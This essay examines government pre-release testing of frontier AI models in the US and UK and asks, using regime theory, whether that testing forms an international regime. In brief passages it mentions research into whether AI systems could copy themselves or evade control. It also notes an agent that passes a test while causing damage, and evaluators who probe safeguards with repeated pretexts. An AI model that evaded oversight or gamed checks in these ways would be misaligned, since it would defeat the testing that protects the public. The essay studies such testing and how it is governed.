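# Government Testing of Frontier AI Models: Is It the Start of an International Regime?

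## Who tests frontier AI models for governments

Frontier AI models are those at or near the highest general capability that any developer has reached. In 2026 these are the newest systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a handful of others. Governments set up the first offices to test them in 2023. Britain, the United States, Japan, Singapore, several other countries and the European Union now have one. By May 2026 every major American developer had agreed to let the US office examine models before release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Outside the European Union, these offices depend on the companies' consent.

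### What a test involves

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards work. Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that a developer uses to stop the model from giving dangerous help or acting harmfully. The evaluator gives the model tasks and scores the results.

Scoring is easy when a question has one right answer, but harder for agents, which are models that carry out long chains of steps with real software. Sayash Kapoor, who studies agent evaluations, gave an example to the Associated Press (2026) in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*. If an evaluator checks only that an agent booked a flight, the agent passes regardless of any damage it did along the way. There is still no standard process for testing agents, even on simple tasks like this one.

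In pre-deployment testing, a developer gives an outside evaluator access to a model before the public can use it. The American testing centre, CAISI, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency for measurement and technical standards. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed so that evaluators can measure what the models can do without them.

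A capability test measures what a model can do without safeguards. Evaluators might put the model into a mock company network and count how many steps of a break-in it completes on its own. If the safeguards were on, the model might refuse, and evaluators wouldn't learn whether it could do the task. A safeguard test uses the finished product with its protections on. Evaluators act as a criminal would, asking for help with the same break-in under one pretext after another, and record which pretexts work and how much effort it took to find them.

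A model's capabilities and the strength of its safeguards can differ widely. A highly capable model may have safeguards that withstand weeks of expert effort, while a weak model's safeguards may fail at the first trick with little consequence. Britain's AI Security Institute lists cyber misuse and safeguards as separate research areas, each with its own question. A good result on safeguards offers no reassurance about a thief who copies the model and strips them out, or about an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and alter.

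### From safety to security

The testing offices go back to a summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute that year. The United States announced an institute of the same name at the summit, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, an unofficial wiki page. The Commerce Department put the American institute inside NIST, which does not regulate companies. Elizabeth Kelly became its director in February 2024, and in March it had an initial budget of $10 million. NIST's news list includes a joint pre-deployment test that the two institutes ran while both still had "Safety" in their names.

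Both institutes soon dropped "safety" from their names. Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, renamed the British body the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, according to ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025). Days earlier, Britain had declined to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris. The institute partnered with the Home Office and the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and set up a team on criminal misuse, according to GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*.

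The UK's AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, still studies how reliably AI systems behave as intended, and whether they could copy themselves or evade attempts to control them. Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* described the change as a retreat from work on bias, free speech and "the risks of AI" in favour of cybersecurity and crime, which overstated the retreat from risks.

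The American change went further. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In its announcement, quoted in ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*, the department complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". It also assigned the centre to review foreign systems for their effect on American interests.

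How much changed in practice is debatable. Tom's Hardware judged that the core function stayed largely the same, since CAISI went on testing frontier models for cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons risks. The stated purpose did change. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for CAISI, and none has "safety" in its heading. Two concern the adoption of American AI, at home and abroad. The others are strategic competition between the United States and China, the secure deployment of American AI, and its protection from adversaries. The rivalry also affects which models CAISI tests. In April 2026 it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that it could test without permission because the weights are open.

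According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, one of the centre's current tasks is to represent American interests abroad and "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" by foreign governments. The centre can easily share methods with foreign colleagues while doing this, but it would be awkward for it to help found any international body whose rules bound American companies.

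### The American centre in 2026

The longer name in that title is the current one. At the end of September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* reported. The order is probably why the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Press reports were using the new name by 12 October. The company agreements and most writing about the centre use CAISI, so that name is more useful.

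The centre had three heads in 2026. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, four days into the job. He had given up Anthropic equity to take it. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes the removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. His replacement, Chris Fall, who had served in the Energy Department during Trump's first term, resigned in July (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The Commerce Department gave no reason, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman*.

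Arvind Raman then became acting director. He was also new to his main job as director of NIST, which had announced his confirmation on 6 July (NIST, 2026). In November the centre still had no permanent head.

By then the Commerce Department was also losing control of the centre. On 12 October CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, citing the news site The Information, reported a plan to move three senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. In November two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear political appointees could soften or suppress findings. Others think closeness to the president might bring the centre more prominence and money. Both could happen, and foreign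 governments would find it harder to rely on an evaluator with more money but less independence.

The dispute over publication partly supports the critics. According to Transformer, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments in June 2026, and Congress began asking why in August. NIST's page for the centre does list an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released on 16 June. By mid-November the centre had also issued a guide to handling incidents during training and evaluation, but neither document shows how an unreleased American model performed.

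### Money, staff and legal footing

In November 2026 the Slovenian newspaper Delo published a Project Syndicate article by Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute and Simon Hedlin, an AI policy researcher. They put the American centre's budget at $15 million a year and the British institute's at nearly $90 million. Both figures are accurate, though the American one needs some explanation.

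The centre had roughly $15 million to spend in 2026, of which Congress provided $10 million. The statement that accompanied the 2026 spending law, which Federal Budget IQ quotes, allows "up to $10,000,000" for the centre. A group of House members cited the same sum in an April 2026 letter, *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding*. The other $5 million was borrowed. According to IFP, a Washington think tank, a federal fund for modernizing government technology lent the centre $10 million, spread over fiscal years 2025 and 2026.

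Britain's AI Security Institute reports funding of £66 million per financial year, or nearly $90 million at about $1.35 to the pound. Published comparisons with American funding differ because some count the loan and others don't. Transformer says the British institute has almost six times CAISI's funding, which fits the $15 million figure. The Associated Press counts only the $10 million and puts the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one.

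The American institute also started with $10 million in 2024, which is about half of one per cent of NIST's $1.85 billion budget. IFP estimated that even a minimal CAISI, running basic evaluations and writing baseline standards, would need $26 million a year. The imbalance between the two countries favours Britain, although far more of the industry is in the United States. Lee and Hedlin cite the Stanford AI Index, which counted 59 notable models from American developers in 2025 and one from Britain.

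Elsewhere the evaluators sit inside larger bodies, which makes their budgets hard to compare with these two.

| Evaluator | Legal basis | Budget and staff | Powers over developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, United States | Part of NIST, in the Commerce Department; no statute of its own | $10 million for fiscal 2026, plus about $5 million in loan money; less than a third of the British institute's staff | None; voluntary agreements |
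| UK AISI | Part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology; no statute of its own | £66 million a year; more than 100 technical staff | None; voluntary access |
| EU AI Office | Part of the European Commission, with tasks under the EU's AI Act | Within the Commission's budget and staff | The Commission can demand access to models and impose fines |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute | Part of a public body, the Information-technology Promotion Agency | Within the host agency | None |
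| Singapore's AI Safety Institute | A centre at Nanyang Technological University, by government designation | Within the university centre | None |

Besides its funding and staff, the British institute has priority access to public computing resources worth over £1.5 billion, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. Transformer notes that OpenAI's published documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models credit the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities, and CAISI with none. This is suggestive, but the companies chose what to publish. CAISI's agreements also allow for tests in classified settings, and findings from those might never appear in a public document. The American centre has expertise too, since its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, once led model alignment work at OpenAI.

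Nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to consider CAISI's findings. In June 2026, the Commerce Department put temporary export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. CAISI appears to have done its testing only days before, but the magazine Transformer found that the results had little influence on the outcome, which it attributed to a contest among the president's advisers and several business leaders.

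In June the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would write the centre into law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill still needs the approval of both chambers and the president's signature. A statute would make the centre harder to abolish, but would not by itself give it power over developers, which the British institute also lacks.

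China, the other country whose companies build models near the frontier, has no specialized central evaluator. Lee and Hedlin write in Delo that the government has ample power over its technology companies but divides it among the Cyberspace Administration, the industry ministry, the planning commission and other agencies. Some of these agencies lack the technical capacity to assess a frontier model. Many of the people who could do so work in private research institutes that cannot require a company to open its models. The American and British evaluators have roughly the opposite problem, because they have skilled staff but no authority.

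Government testing has become a regular activity. Evaluators from ten jurisdictions meet in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and NIST's news list includes a joint exercise that the British and American bodies ran after both had changed their names. Scholars of world politics define an international regime as a set of principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures around which states' expectations converge. The British and American governments can rename, underfund or move their evaluation offices, and the companies that cooperate with those offices do so voluntarily. Many governments test models and many companies let them, but it is unclear whether that amounts to a regime.

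## What counts as an international regime

The four-part definition of an international regime comes from the political scientist Stephen Krasner (1982), in *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences*. His article introduced a journal issue in which a dozen scholars argued over whether the idea was any use. The parts can be explicit or implicit, so a regime doesn't need a treaty. Krasner defined each part separately, and each has a possible counterpart in AI testing. (The AI examples here are hypothetical.)

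- Principles are "beliefs of fact, causation, and rectitude". Governments might share a belief that frontier models can give attackers dangerous help, and that tests can reveal this before release.
- Norms are "standards of behavior defined in terms of rights and obligations". Governments might hold that any country with a frontier developer ought to test its models, and ought to warn other countries of a serious danger.
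- Rules are "specific prescriptions or proscriptions for action". A rule might require developers to hand over every new model a fixed number of days before release, in a version without safeguards.
- Decision-making procedures are "prevailing practices for making and implementing collective choice". The members might meet once a year and vote on which tests to add.

Krasner gave principles and norms more weight than rules and procedures. A regime continues if its members change the rules but keep the norms, whereas abandoning the norms ends or replaces it. A regime can also weaken when practice departs from norms that members still profess. In Krasner's example, the protection of diplomats, governments bug embassies and post spies under diplomatic cover, but their secrecy suggests that they still accept the norm. Iran challenged the norm itself when groups with its government's approval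 seized American diplomats.

A new pass mark for a cyber test would be a change of rules. The American centre's shift from safety to security is harder to classify. Its evaluators kept testing for much the same dangers, but the Commerce Department gave the work a different purpose, which counts as a change of principles.

Robert Keohane (1984), in *After Hegemony*, doubted that the four parts could be separated cleanly, because norms and rules overlap. He looked instead for injunctions, or instructions about what members must or must not do. He thought the most important injunctions are specific enough that an observer can identify violations, and important enough that changing them affects behaviour. "Make AI safe" is too vague, since nobody could show that a government had broken it. A requirement to use a common file format for test results would be easy to check, but a breach would hardly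 matter. An instruction to delay a model's release until evaluators have finished testing it would meet both conditions.

Keohane gives oil as an example of a regime that ended. Before the Second World War, a few companies followed agreements about where to produce oil and how to market it, and avoided competing with one another. He counts this as a regime, though a weak one after the war, when the ban on price-cutting was more a matter of company practice than of formal rules. By the late 1960s the regime had ended. Companies and governments still tried to form cartels, but no injunction remained that all the influential actors accepted as obligatory. So companies can be the main parties to a regime, and much activity can continue without a regime.

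Krasner and Keohane differ over self-interest. Krasner wrote that regime behaviour can't rest only on short-term calculations of interest. He used an example from Robert Jervis, another contributor to the 1982 issue, about Korea and other limited wars. The two sides observed restraints such as not bombing each other's sanctuaries, but only for as long as restraint suited them, so Jervis didn't count this as a regime. Keohane allows for norms that members adopt for selfish reasons. The two views are closer than they look, because a selfish government may keep an inconvenient promise now for what it expects to gain later. A government could test models purely for its own security and still belong to a regime, but there would be little reason to speak of a regime if it dropped the tests the first time they became inconvenient.

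### Harmony, networks, organisations and regime complexes

Keohane also distinguished cooperation from harmony. Harmony exists when each actor's policy, pursued without regard for the others, happens to help them. Cooperation requires at least one actor to adjust its policy. If the policies clash and no one tries to adjust, the result is discord. Britain and the United States are in harmony to the extent that both want to find dangerous flaws in the same American models. They are cooperating once one of them delays a test to suit the other or shares a finding it would rather keep to itself.

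A single act of cooperation isn't a regime. Krasner, following Keohane, treats agreements as ad hoc and often one-off, whereas regimes make further agreements easier to reach. By this distinction, a joint test of one model is an agreement. If the next joint test took less bargaining because both sides already knew their obligations to each other, that would be evidence of a regime.

Networks of officials also resemble regimes. In *A New World Order* (2004), the international lawyer Anne-Marie Slaughter described how regulators, judges and other officials deal directly with their foreign counterparts. They exchange information, help one another enforce national laws and align their rules, often without a treaty. Bank supervisors on the Basel Committee are a well-known example. Officials in a network may come to hold one another to shared norms, or they may only exchange information. The existence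 of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore doesn't settle whether government testing of AI models is becoming a regime.

A formal organisation has members, staff, a budget and usually a charter. A regime needs none of these, and an organisation can continue to exist long after governments have stopped caring about its rules.

A "regime complex" is a set of partly overlapping institutions that govern one area with no single body above them. Keohane and David Victor applied the term to climate change in 2011, describing a loosely coupled set of specific regimes that falls between one integrated regime and a collection of unconnected arrangements. On their account, some of the parts must themselves be regimes.

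### Two borderline cases

The Missile Technology Control Regime is called a regime but is not based on a treaty. Seven industrial democracies set it up in 1987 to limit the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons, and it has since grown to 35 members. Members follow common guidelines and a common list of equipment, and each government applies the guidelines through its own export law. The strictest guideline sets a strong presumption against exporting complete systems that can carry a 500-kilogram payload at least 300 kilometres. Members tell one another when they refuse a sale, so that no other member approves the same sale without first consulting the one that refused. They make joint decisions by consensus.

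The Missile Technology Control Regime has all four parts of Krasner's definition. Its members believe that the spread of the missiles it covers is dangerous, accept that they shouldn't contribute to it, follow specific rules on exports and have a way of changing those rules. They have no joint means of punishing one another. The United States sought looser rules on large drones but failed to win consensus, and in July 2020 it announced that it would treat the slower ones as if they belonged to a less restricted category. In Krasner's terms the regime weakened, but the American government still claimed to be following it, saying that the guidelines gave it this discretion.

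An AI testing regime could therefore exist without a treaty. But an important difference from missile controls is that an American developer can legally decline a government test, whereas an exporter that ignores a missile control breaks its own country's law. Keohane argued that regimes work by influencing national controls, and the United States so far has little national control over model releases for a regime to influence.

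Suppose two governments download the same published cyber test and run it on every new model. Their methods match, but neither has promised the other anything, and neither would complain if the other stopped. On Krasner's and Keohane's accounts, this is not a regime, because neither government expects anything of the other.

The narrower definition is more useful here than the broad one proposed by Donald Puchala and Raymond Hopkins, who held that a regime exists wherever behaviour in some area follows a discernible pattern. Keohane replied that this makes "regime" another word for "system". The broad definition would also settle the question about AI testing in advance, since governments plainly test models in a regular way.

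The broader view does make a sound point about how regimes begin. Oran Young argued that patterned behaviour tends to create shared expectations, so that anyone who departs from the pattern risks a rebuke. Krasner notes that much Western commercial law grew out of private arrangements that merchants had made for their own convenience. Similarly, the two governments with the same cyber test might come to expect each other to keep using it. If one stopped and the other complained, that would be a sign that such an expectation had formed.

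### Why states build regimes

Governments dislike constraints, so the existence of regimes needs explaining. Arthur Stein, whose argument Krasner summarises, described two situations in which self-interested states do better by deciding jointly. In a dilemma of common interests, each state has a reason to cheat, but all are worse off if they all do. They can solve this through collaboration, agreeing on what each must do and watching for cheating. In a dilemma of common aversions, states only need to avoid a particular clash, much as drivers need to agree on a side of the road. Coordination is enough, and it largely enforces itself. Krasner doubted that coordination alone is a regime, because it may need only rules, with no norms or principles behind them.

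AI testing involves both coordination problems and temptations to cheat. If two evaluators can't compare results because they count successful attacks differently, they have a coordination problem, and neither gains from staying incompatible. If a government could gain a commercial or military lead by letting its developers skip a test, that government has a reason to cheat.

Keohane argued that states would want a standing regime for such problems, instead of striking a new bargain each time, because regimes make bargains easier to reach. They improve the information each side has about the other, make talks easier to organise, and establish who is responsible for what. These benefits are largest when one party knows much more than the others or has reason to be dishonest. That describes a frontier developer and, to a lesser degree, the government that tests its models.

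Someone still has to create and maintain the regime. One long-standing view is that a dominant state does this, and takes on the burden because it likes the results. Stein thought that a dominant state's decline could strengthen cooperation, since smaller states would have to start contributing. Keohane argued that regimes are easier to maintain than to create, so they can outlast the conditions that produced them. The United States has most of the leading developers, but its evaluation centre has a small budget, and it isn't clear that the country wants this role.

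New knowledge can also change what states will accept. Quarantine rules were largely a matter of politics until scientists found the microbe that causes cholera and showed that mosquitoes carry yellow fever. After that, governments could base common rules on facts they all accepted. Supporters of AI testing might hope for something similar from a science of evaluation. But Krasner points out that knowledge has little independent effect unless policymakers on all sides believe it, so good science alone would not be enough.

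### Cheating and detection in a repeated game

The prisoner's dilemma shows why information matters. Suppose two governments promise to keep their developers from releasing a model until evaluators have tested it. In each round, a government either keeps the promise or cheats by secretly letting its developer skip the test. If both keep it, each gets a reward R = 3. If both cheat, each gets P = 1. If only one cheats, it gets T = 5 and the other gets S = 0.

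If the two sides play only once, each does better by cheating, because it gets 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other cheats. So both cheat and get 1, though each would have got 3 if both had cooperated.

Now suppose they play indefinitely. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that each government gives to the next round relative to the present one. Each keeps its promise until it detects cheating, and from then on never cooperates again. Keeping the promise for ever is worth

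R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1−δ).

If detection takes k rounds, a cheater collects T in each of those rounds and P in every round afterwards. That is worth

[T(1−δ^k) + δ^k P]/(1−δ).

Keeping the promise is at least as good when R ≥ T − δ^k(T−P), which rearranges to

δ^k ≥ (T−R)/(T−P).

The numerator is what a cheater gains in each round before detection, and the denominator is how far its payoff falls afterwards. With these numbers the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. S doesn't appear because the condition concerns only the government considering cheating. The longer detection takes, the more patient the governments have to be. The last column shows a more demanding agreement, which raises the reward to 4 but the temptation to 8. It also lowers S to −1, since a government that keeps a demanding promise alone loses more.

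| Rounds before detection (k) | Minimum δ when T=5, R=3, P=1 | Minimum δ when T=8, R=4, P=1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| 12 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

δ also covers the chance that there will be a next round at all. Take a government that discounts the future by 5% a round and sees a 20% chance that the arrangement collapses before the next one. Its δ is 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76, so it would cooperate if detection took two rounds and cheat if it took three. Evaluators who could discover a skipped test sooner might make the difference.

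Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, worked through a similar game about tariffs. Both states begin with tariffs of 100%. An agreement to cut them by 5% survives if each state can punish cheating for two periods. Larger cuts need longer punishments because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the treaty. Even a threat of permanent punishment supports a cut of only about 37%.

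Meeting the model's condition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. If two governments each expect the other to cheat, both will cheat, and neither gains by stopping alone. In the model, cheating is certain to be detected once k rounds have passed, but real evidence can be disputed, and a government that never forgives would sometimes end the agreement over a false alarm. When many states are involved, abandoning the agreement also punishes those that kept it.

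Other assumptions fit AI poorly. The players in the game are governments, but companies build the AI models and may hide things from their own government. Every round of the game is also the same, but many people fear that a lead in AI could become permanent. As T grows, the right-hand side approaches 1, and hardly any government is patient enough to cooperate, however quickly cheating is detected. Finally, each player cares about its own payoff. If two rivals care only about the gap between them, one's gain is the other's loss, and Krasner holds that regimes are irrelevant in such a contest.

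Detecting violations also does nothing unless someone responds. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, Japan built a cruiser, the *Atago*, that was 20% larger than it had announced. American officials missed most of the Japanese violations, and domestic politics kept them from responding effectively to the ones they knew about or suspected.

### Susan Strange's dragons

The best-known attack on the idea appeared in the same journal issue as Krasner's definition. In *Cave! hic dragones* (1982; Spanish translation 2009), Susan Strange of the London School of Economics warned young scholars of five dangers, which she called dragons. She argued that the study of regimes was a passing American fashion and that the concept was vague, biased towards order, too static and too focused on states.

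She complained that the term "regime" was vague because contributors used it to mean different things. Some meant an arrangement that governments had negotiated, usually with an organisation to help run it, while others meant almost any reasonably stable distribution of power.

Strange thought the word "regime" implied an order that didn't exist. In French, a *régime* can be a diet or a government, and both involve consistent discipline over time. World politics has no authority that could impose such discipline. The arrangements called regimes, she wrote, are "only too easily upset" when bargaining power or governments' view of the national interest changes.

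She blamed technology for many such changes. Agreements on fishing rights had lasted for years until better ships, sonar and cold storage made it possible to catch and keep far more fish, and the agreements no longer suited the parties. AI capabilities change much faster than fishing boats did, and governments may learn little about a 2026 model from a test that mattered to them in 2024.

Strange also distinguished three purposes that international organisations serve. The strategic purpose is to serve the foreign policy of the dominant state. The adaptive purpose is to help states keep their autonomy while they benefit from an open world economy. The symbolic purpose is to let governments endorse shared ideals while doing as they like. This distinction also applies to AI declarations, because a government that signs a statement on the importance of testing may have accepted an obligation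 or may only have made a symbolic gesture.

Strange's critics had several replies. Krasner (1982), in *Regimes and the limits of realism*, argued that regimes can lag behind changes in the distribution of power, in which case they do more than reflect it. *Theories of International Regimes* (1997), by Hasenclever, Mayer and Rittberger, reported strong interest in the subject more than twenty years after it began, which suggests that it was not a passing fashion. *Cave 'Cave! Hic dragones'* defended the concept from a left-wing critical position, arguing that Strange had underrated its originality and exaggerated how far it committed anyone to a static, state-centred picture. On the other side, an article on E-IR, a website about international relations, asked how many people had turned to regime theory when the financial crisis broke in 2007. That seems a little unfair, since a concept can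 identify a pattern of cooperation without explaining a banking collapse.

Choosing one meaning of "regime" and keeping to it solves the problem of vagueness, and Keohane's test of specific and consequential injunctions does this reasonably well. Answering Strange's point about order requires evidence from each case. Here, that would be an example of a government that kept its testing commitments after its interests or leaders had changed. Her objection to the focus on states is especially strong for AI, because companies own the models and decide when to release them.

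### High compliance and shallow promises

Downs and colleagues give a reason for caution about treating compliance as strong evidence of a regime, even if every government and company keeps its promises about testing. They were answering scholars such as Abram and Antonia Chayes, whom they call the managerial school. These scholars had found that states mostly comply with international agreements, and that punishment has little to do with it. In their view, states that fall short usually do so because of unclear treaties, a lack of capacity or unexpected social and economic change, and the remedies are openness, technical help and better ways of settling disputes.

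Downs and colleagues compared this to judging school orchestras by counting their mistakes. A school board member finds that orchestras in her district make as few mistakes as those in a neighbouring one, despite a 75% cut in rehearsals. She concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money, but her orchestras may have switched to easier music. States also choose which promises to make, and they tend to avoid those they would find hard to keep.

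The comparison should therefore account for difficulty, which Downs and colleagues call the depth of cooperation. An agreement is deep to the extent that it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Many successful treaties look shallow by this measure. The first US-Soviet strategic arms agreement froze land-based missile launchers at roughly the existing level. Its successor, SALT II, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70%. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before governments had ratified the Montreal Protocol.

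The managerial school has good replies. Chayes and Chayes argue that openness deters cheating even without sanctions, because a state that expects to be caught expects to gain less from cheating. The treaties at the end of the Cold War also made deep cuts in missiles and conventional forces with little provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues accept that such cases exist, though they suspect that the collapse of the Soviet system explains much of the reduction. They also concede that their argument "fizzles" if most of the important problems turn out to involve coordination, where states have little temptation to cheat.

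Shallow agreements can deepen. Under the old rules of world trade, a country that lost a dispute could veto the ruling, and members authorised sanctions only once. When governments agreed on more demanding rules in the 1990s, they also made retaliation close to automatic. Modest promises on AI testing could develop in the same way, but if Downs and colleagues are right, governments would have to add enforcement as the promises became more demanding.

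For AI, it is hard to estimate what would have happened anyway. A developer that already pays outside experts to attack its models gives up little by letting a government team do the same. If it delayed a profitable release because of that team's findings, the commitment would look much deeper.

### Scholars on whether AI has a regime

The debate about governing AI internationally began with proposals for a single institution. In spring 2023 three founders of OpenAI, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, proposed a body for superintelligence modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, soon supported the idea. Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, instead forecast several institutions working within and across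 different areas. Johannes Geith's *The Birth of the AI Regime Complex* also described a variety of young and partly overlapping arrangements, with no central regulator.

Others were more doubtful. *Global Governance of Digital Economy* (2024), from the European regulation research centre CERRE, argued that the many dimensions of AI prevent a unified regime. *Global AI governance* (2024), an article in the journal *International Affairs*, mapped a "nascent landscape of international regimes" but found that a governance deficit remained because initiatives were weak, there were gaps between them, and it was difficult to agree on anything better. In *The AI Governance Arms Race*, Raluca Csernatoni (2024) described a web of competing initiatives and urged governments to move from symbolic gestures to enforceable commitments.

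These positions conflict less than their titles suggest. AI can lack a unified regime and still have a regime complex, and Klein and Patrick would presumably agree that no single body is in charge. The disagreement is about the institutions that make up the complex. If Keohane and Victor are right that a regime complex consists of regimes, at least some of these overlapping institutions must create expectations that governments treat as binding in practice. Csernatoni's complaint about symbolic gestures suggests that many did not in 2024.

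None of these works settles whether government testing counts as a regime. They cover AI governance as a whole, from ethics principles to regulation, and the 2024 publications came out before all the major American developers had agreed to pre-release tests. Testing could be a regime even if the rest of AI governance lacks one, or it could be an active technical programme within a broader regime complex.

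### What "emerging" has to mean

Almost any activity could be the early stage of something larger. If every new meeting counts as progress and every setback as a normal part of development, no evidence could refute the claim that a regime is emerging. The term "emerging" therefore needs a stricter definition.

Government testing can reasonably be called the start of an international regime if it meets two conditions. First, at least two governments must already treat some specific testing conduct as an obligation to each other, so that one would complain if the other failed to meet it. Second, more of the missing parts of Krasner's definition must have appeared than disappeared between the Bletchley summit of November 2023 and the end of 2026. More tests, signatures or meetings don't satisfy either condition on their own, because all of them can increase while governments still expect nothing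 of one another.

The claim should also be one that later events could prove wrong. If a regime is emerging in 2026, then by the end of 2028 several governments should have accepted at least one common rule that an outsider could detect them breaking. If they have not, the claim fails. It would be seriously weakened before then if a major government stopped testing, or stopped sharing its findings, and the others treated that as purely that government's own business.

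Five questions apply the definition to AI testing.

- **Access:** Can evaluators count on getting the strongest models, early enough and with enough freedom to test them properly? A norm of testing before release means little if a developer can withdraw whenever it likes.
- **Measurement:** Do the tests produce results that different governments would accept? Shared principles depend on some agreement about the facts, and evaluators can't detect a broken promise sooner if they can't agree on what a test showed.
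- **Coordination:** Do governments adjust their testing to one another, or do they run similar programmes side by side? Only adjustment counts as cooperation in Keohane's sense.
- **Obligation:** What has anyone actually promised, how precisely, and what happens after a breach? The promises should also require something that governments and companies wouldn't have done anyway.
- **Participation:** Do the states and developers that matter most take part? Keohane judged that oil no longer had a regime once the influential actors had stopped accepting the same obligations, and an AI regime without China or a leading developer would face the same doubt.

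## What the companies have agreed to let governments test

A developer can truthfully claim that it gives evaluators access to its models while letting them learn very little. One evaluator might get a few days with a finished product, through the same interface that customers use. Another might get unfinished versions months ahead, along with the company's own records of how it trained them. Six things make most of the difference:

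- Which version the evaluator gets. Developers save copies of a model as they train it, called checkpoints, and a test of an early checkpoint may not describe the model that the public later uses.
- How long before release the evaluator gets it.
- Whether the safeguards are on or off.
- How deep the access goes. With the shallowest kind, the evaluator sends prompts and reads the answers. A deeper kind adds the raw chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The deepest includes the weights, the numbers the model learned in training, so that the evaluator can study its inner workings or retrain it.
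- Who sees the results, and who can stop their publication.
- Whether the evaluator can delay the release.

A company can give an evaluator generous access to a model and still require approval before the evaluator publishes its findings. In June 2026 METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, published its assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had given METR the final checkpoint, the raw chain of thought and a version without safeguards, which is more access than outside testers usually get. But METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post before METR could publish it. METR explained these conditions at the top of the post. Government evaluators have published much less about their own terms.

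### The agreements with the American centre

OpenAI and Anthropic made the first agreements with the American centre in August 2024, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. The Trump administration later renegotiated both. On 5 May 2026 the centre announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (Axios, 2026) described these as a sharp change from the White House's policy of fast innovation without guardrails.

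The 2024 agreements were made under Joe Biden. Trump repealed Biden's AI guardrails within hours of returning to office, but his administration kept the testing agreements and added to them. This is some evidence against Susan Strange's view that such arrangements collapse when governments change their minds, though it is limited because the agreements are between one government and its own companies.

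The centre's parent agency, NIST, has published a few of the terms. The agreements cover classified testing, tests before and after release, and joint research. Evaluators from other parts of government may take part, and TRAINS, a task force of national security experts from several agencies, gives regular feedback. A developer that gives the centre access to a model may therefore be showing it to much of the government.

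NIST's figure of more than 40 evaluations is hard to interpret because the agency did not break it down by company or separate the tests it ran before release from those it ran afterwards. Developers reduce or remove the safeguards only "frequently", so some of the tests must have used models with their normal protections on. A low score could therefore mean either that a model lacked the capability being tested or that its safeguards kept it from showing that capability.

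The texts of the five agreements don't appear to be public, so outsiders can't tell how many days the centre gets with a model, whether a company may refuse a particular test, how either side can end the arrangement, or what the renegotiation changed. NIST said that the new versions reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan, and that one purpose of the agreements is to understand "the state of international AI competition". A company willing to have its model tested for dangerous abilities might be reluctant to help the government compare it with its rivals.

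In June 2026 Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported a White House directive that limited the centre's role, as concern grew that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. According to press reports, the centre also stopped publishing assessments that month, which made American testing even harder for outsiders to follow, although the companies had agreed to more testing.

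### What Britain's institute gets

Britain's AI Security Institute also tests models with developers' consent. In one of the better documented cases, the institute received an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 22 September 2025, seven days before Anthropic launched the model.

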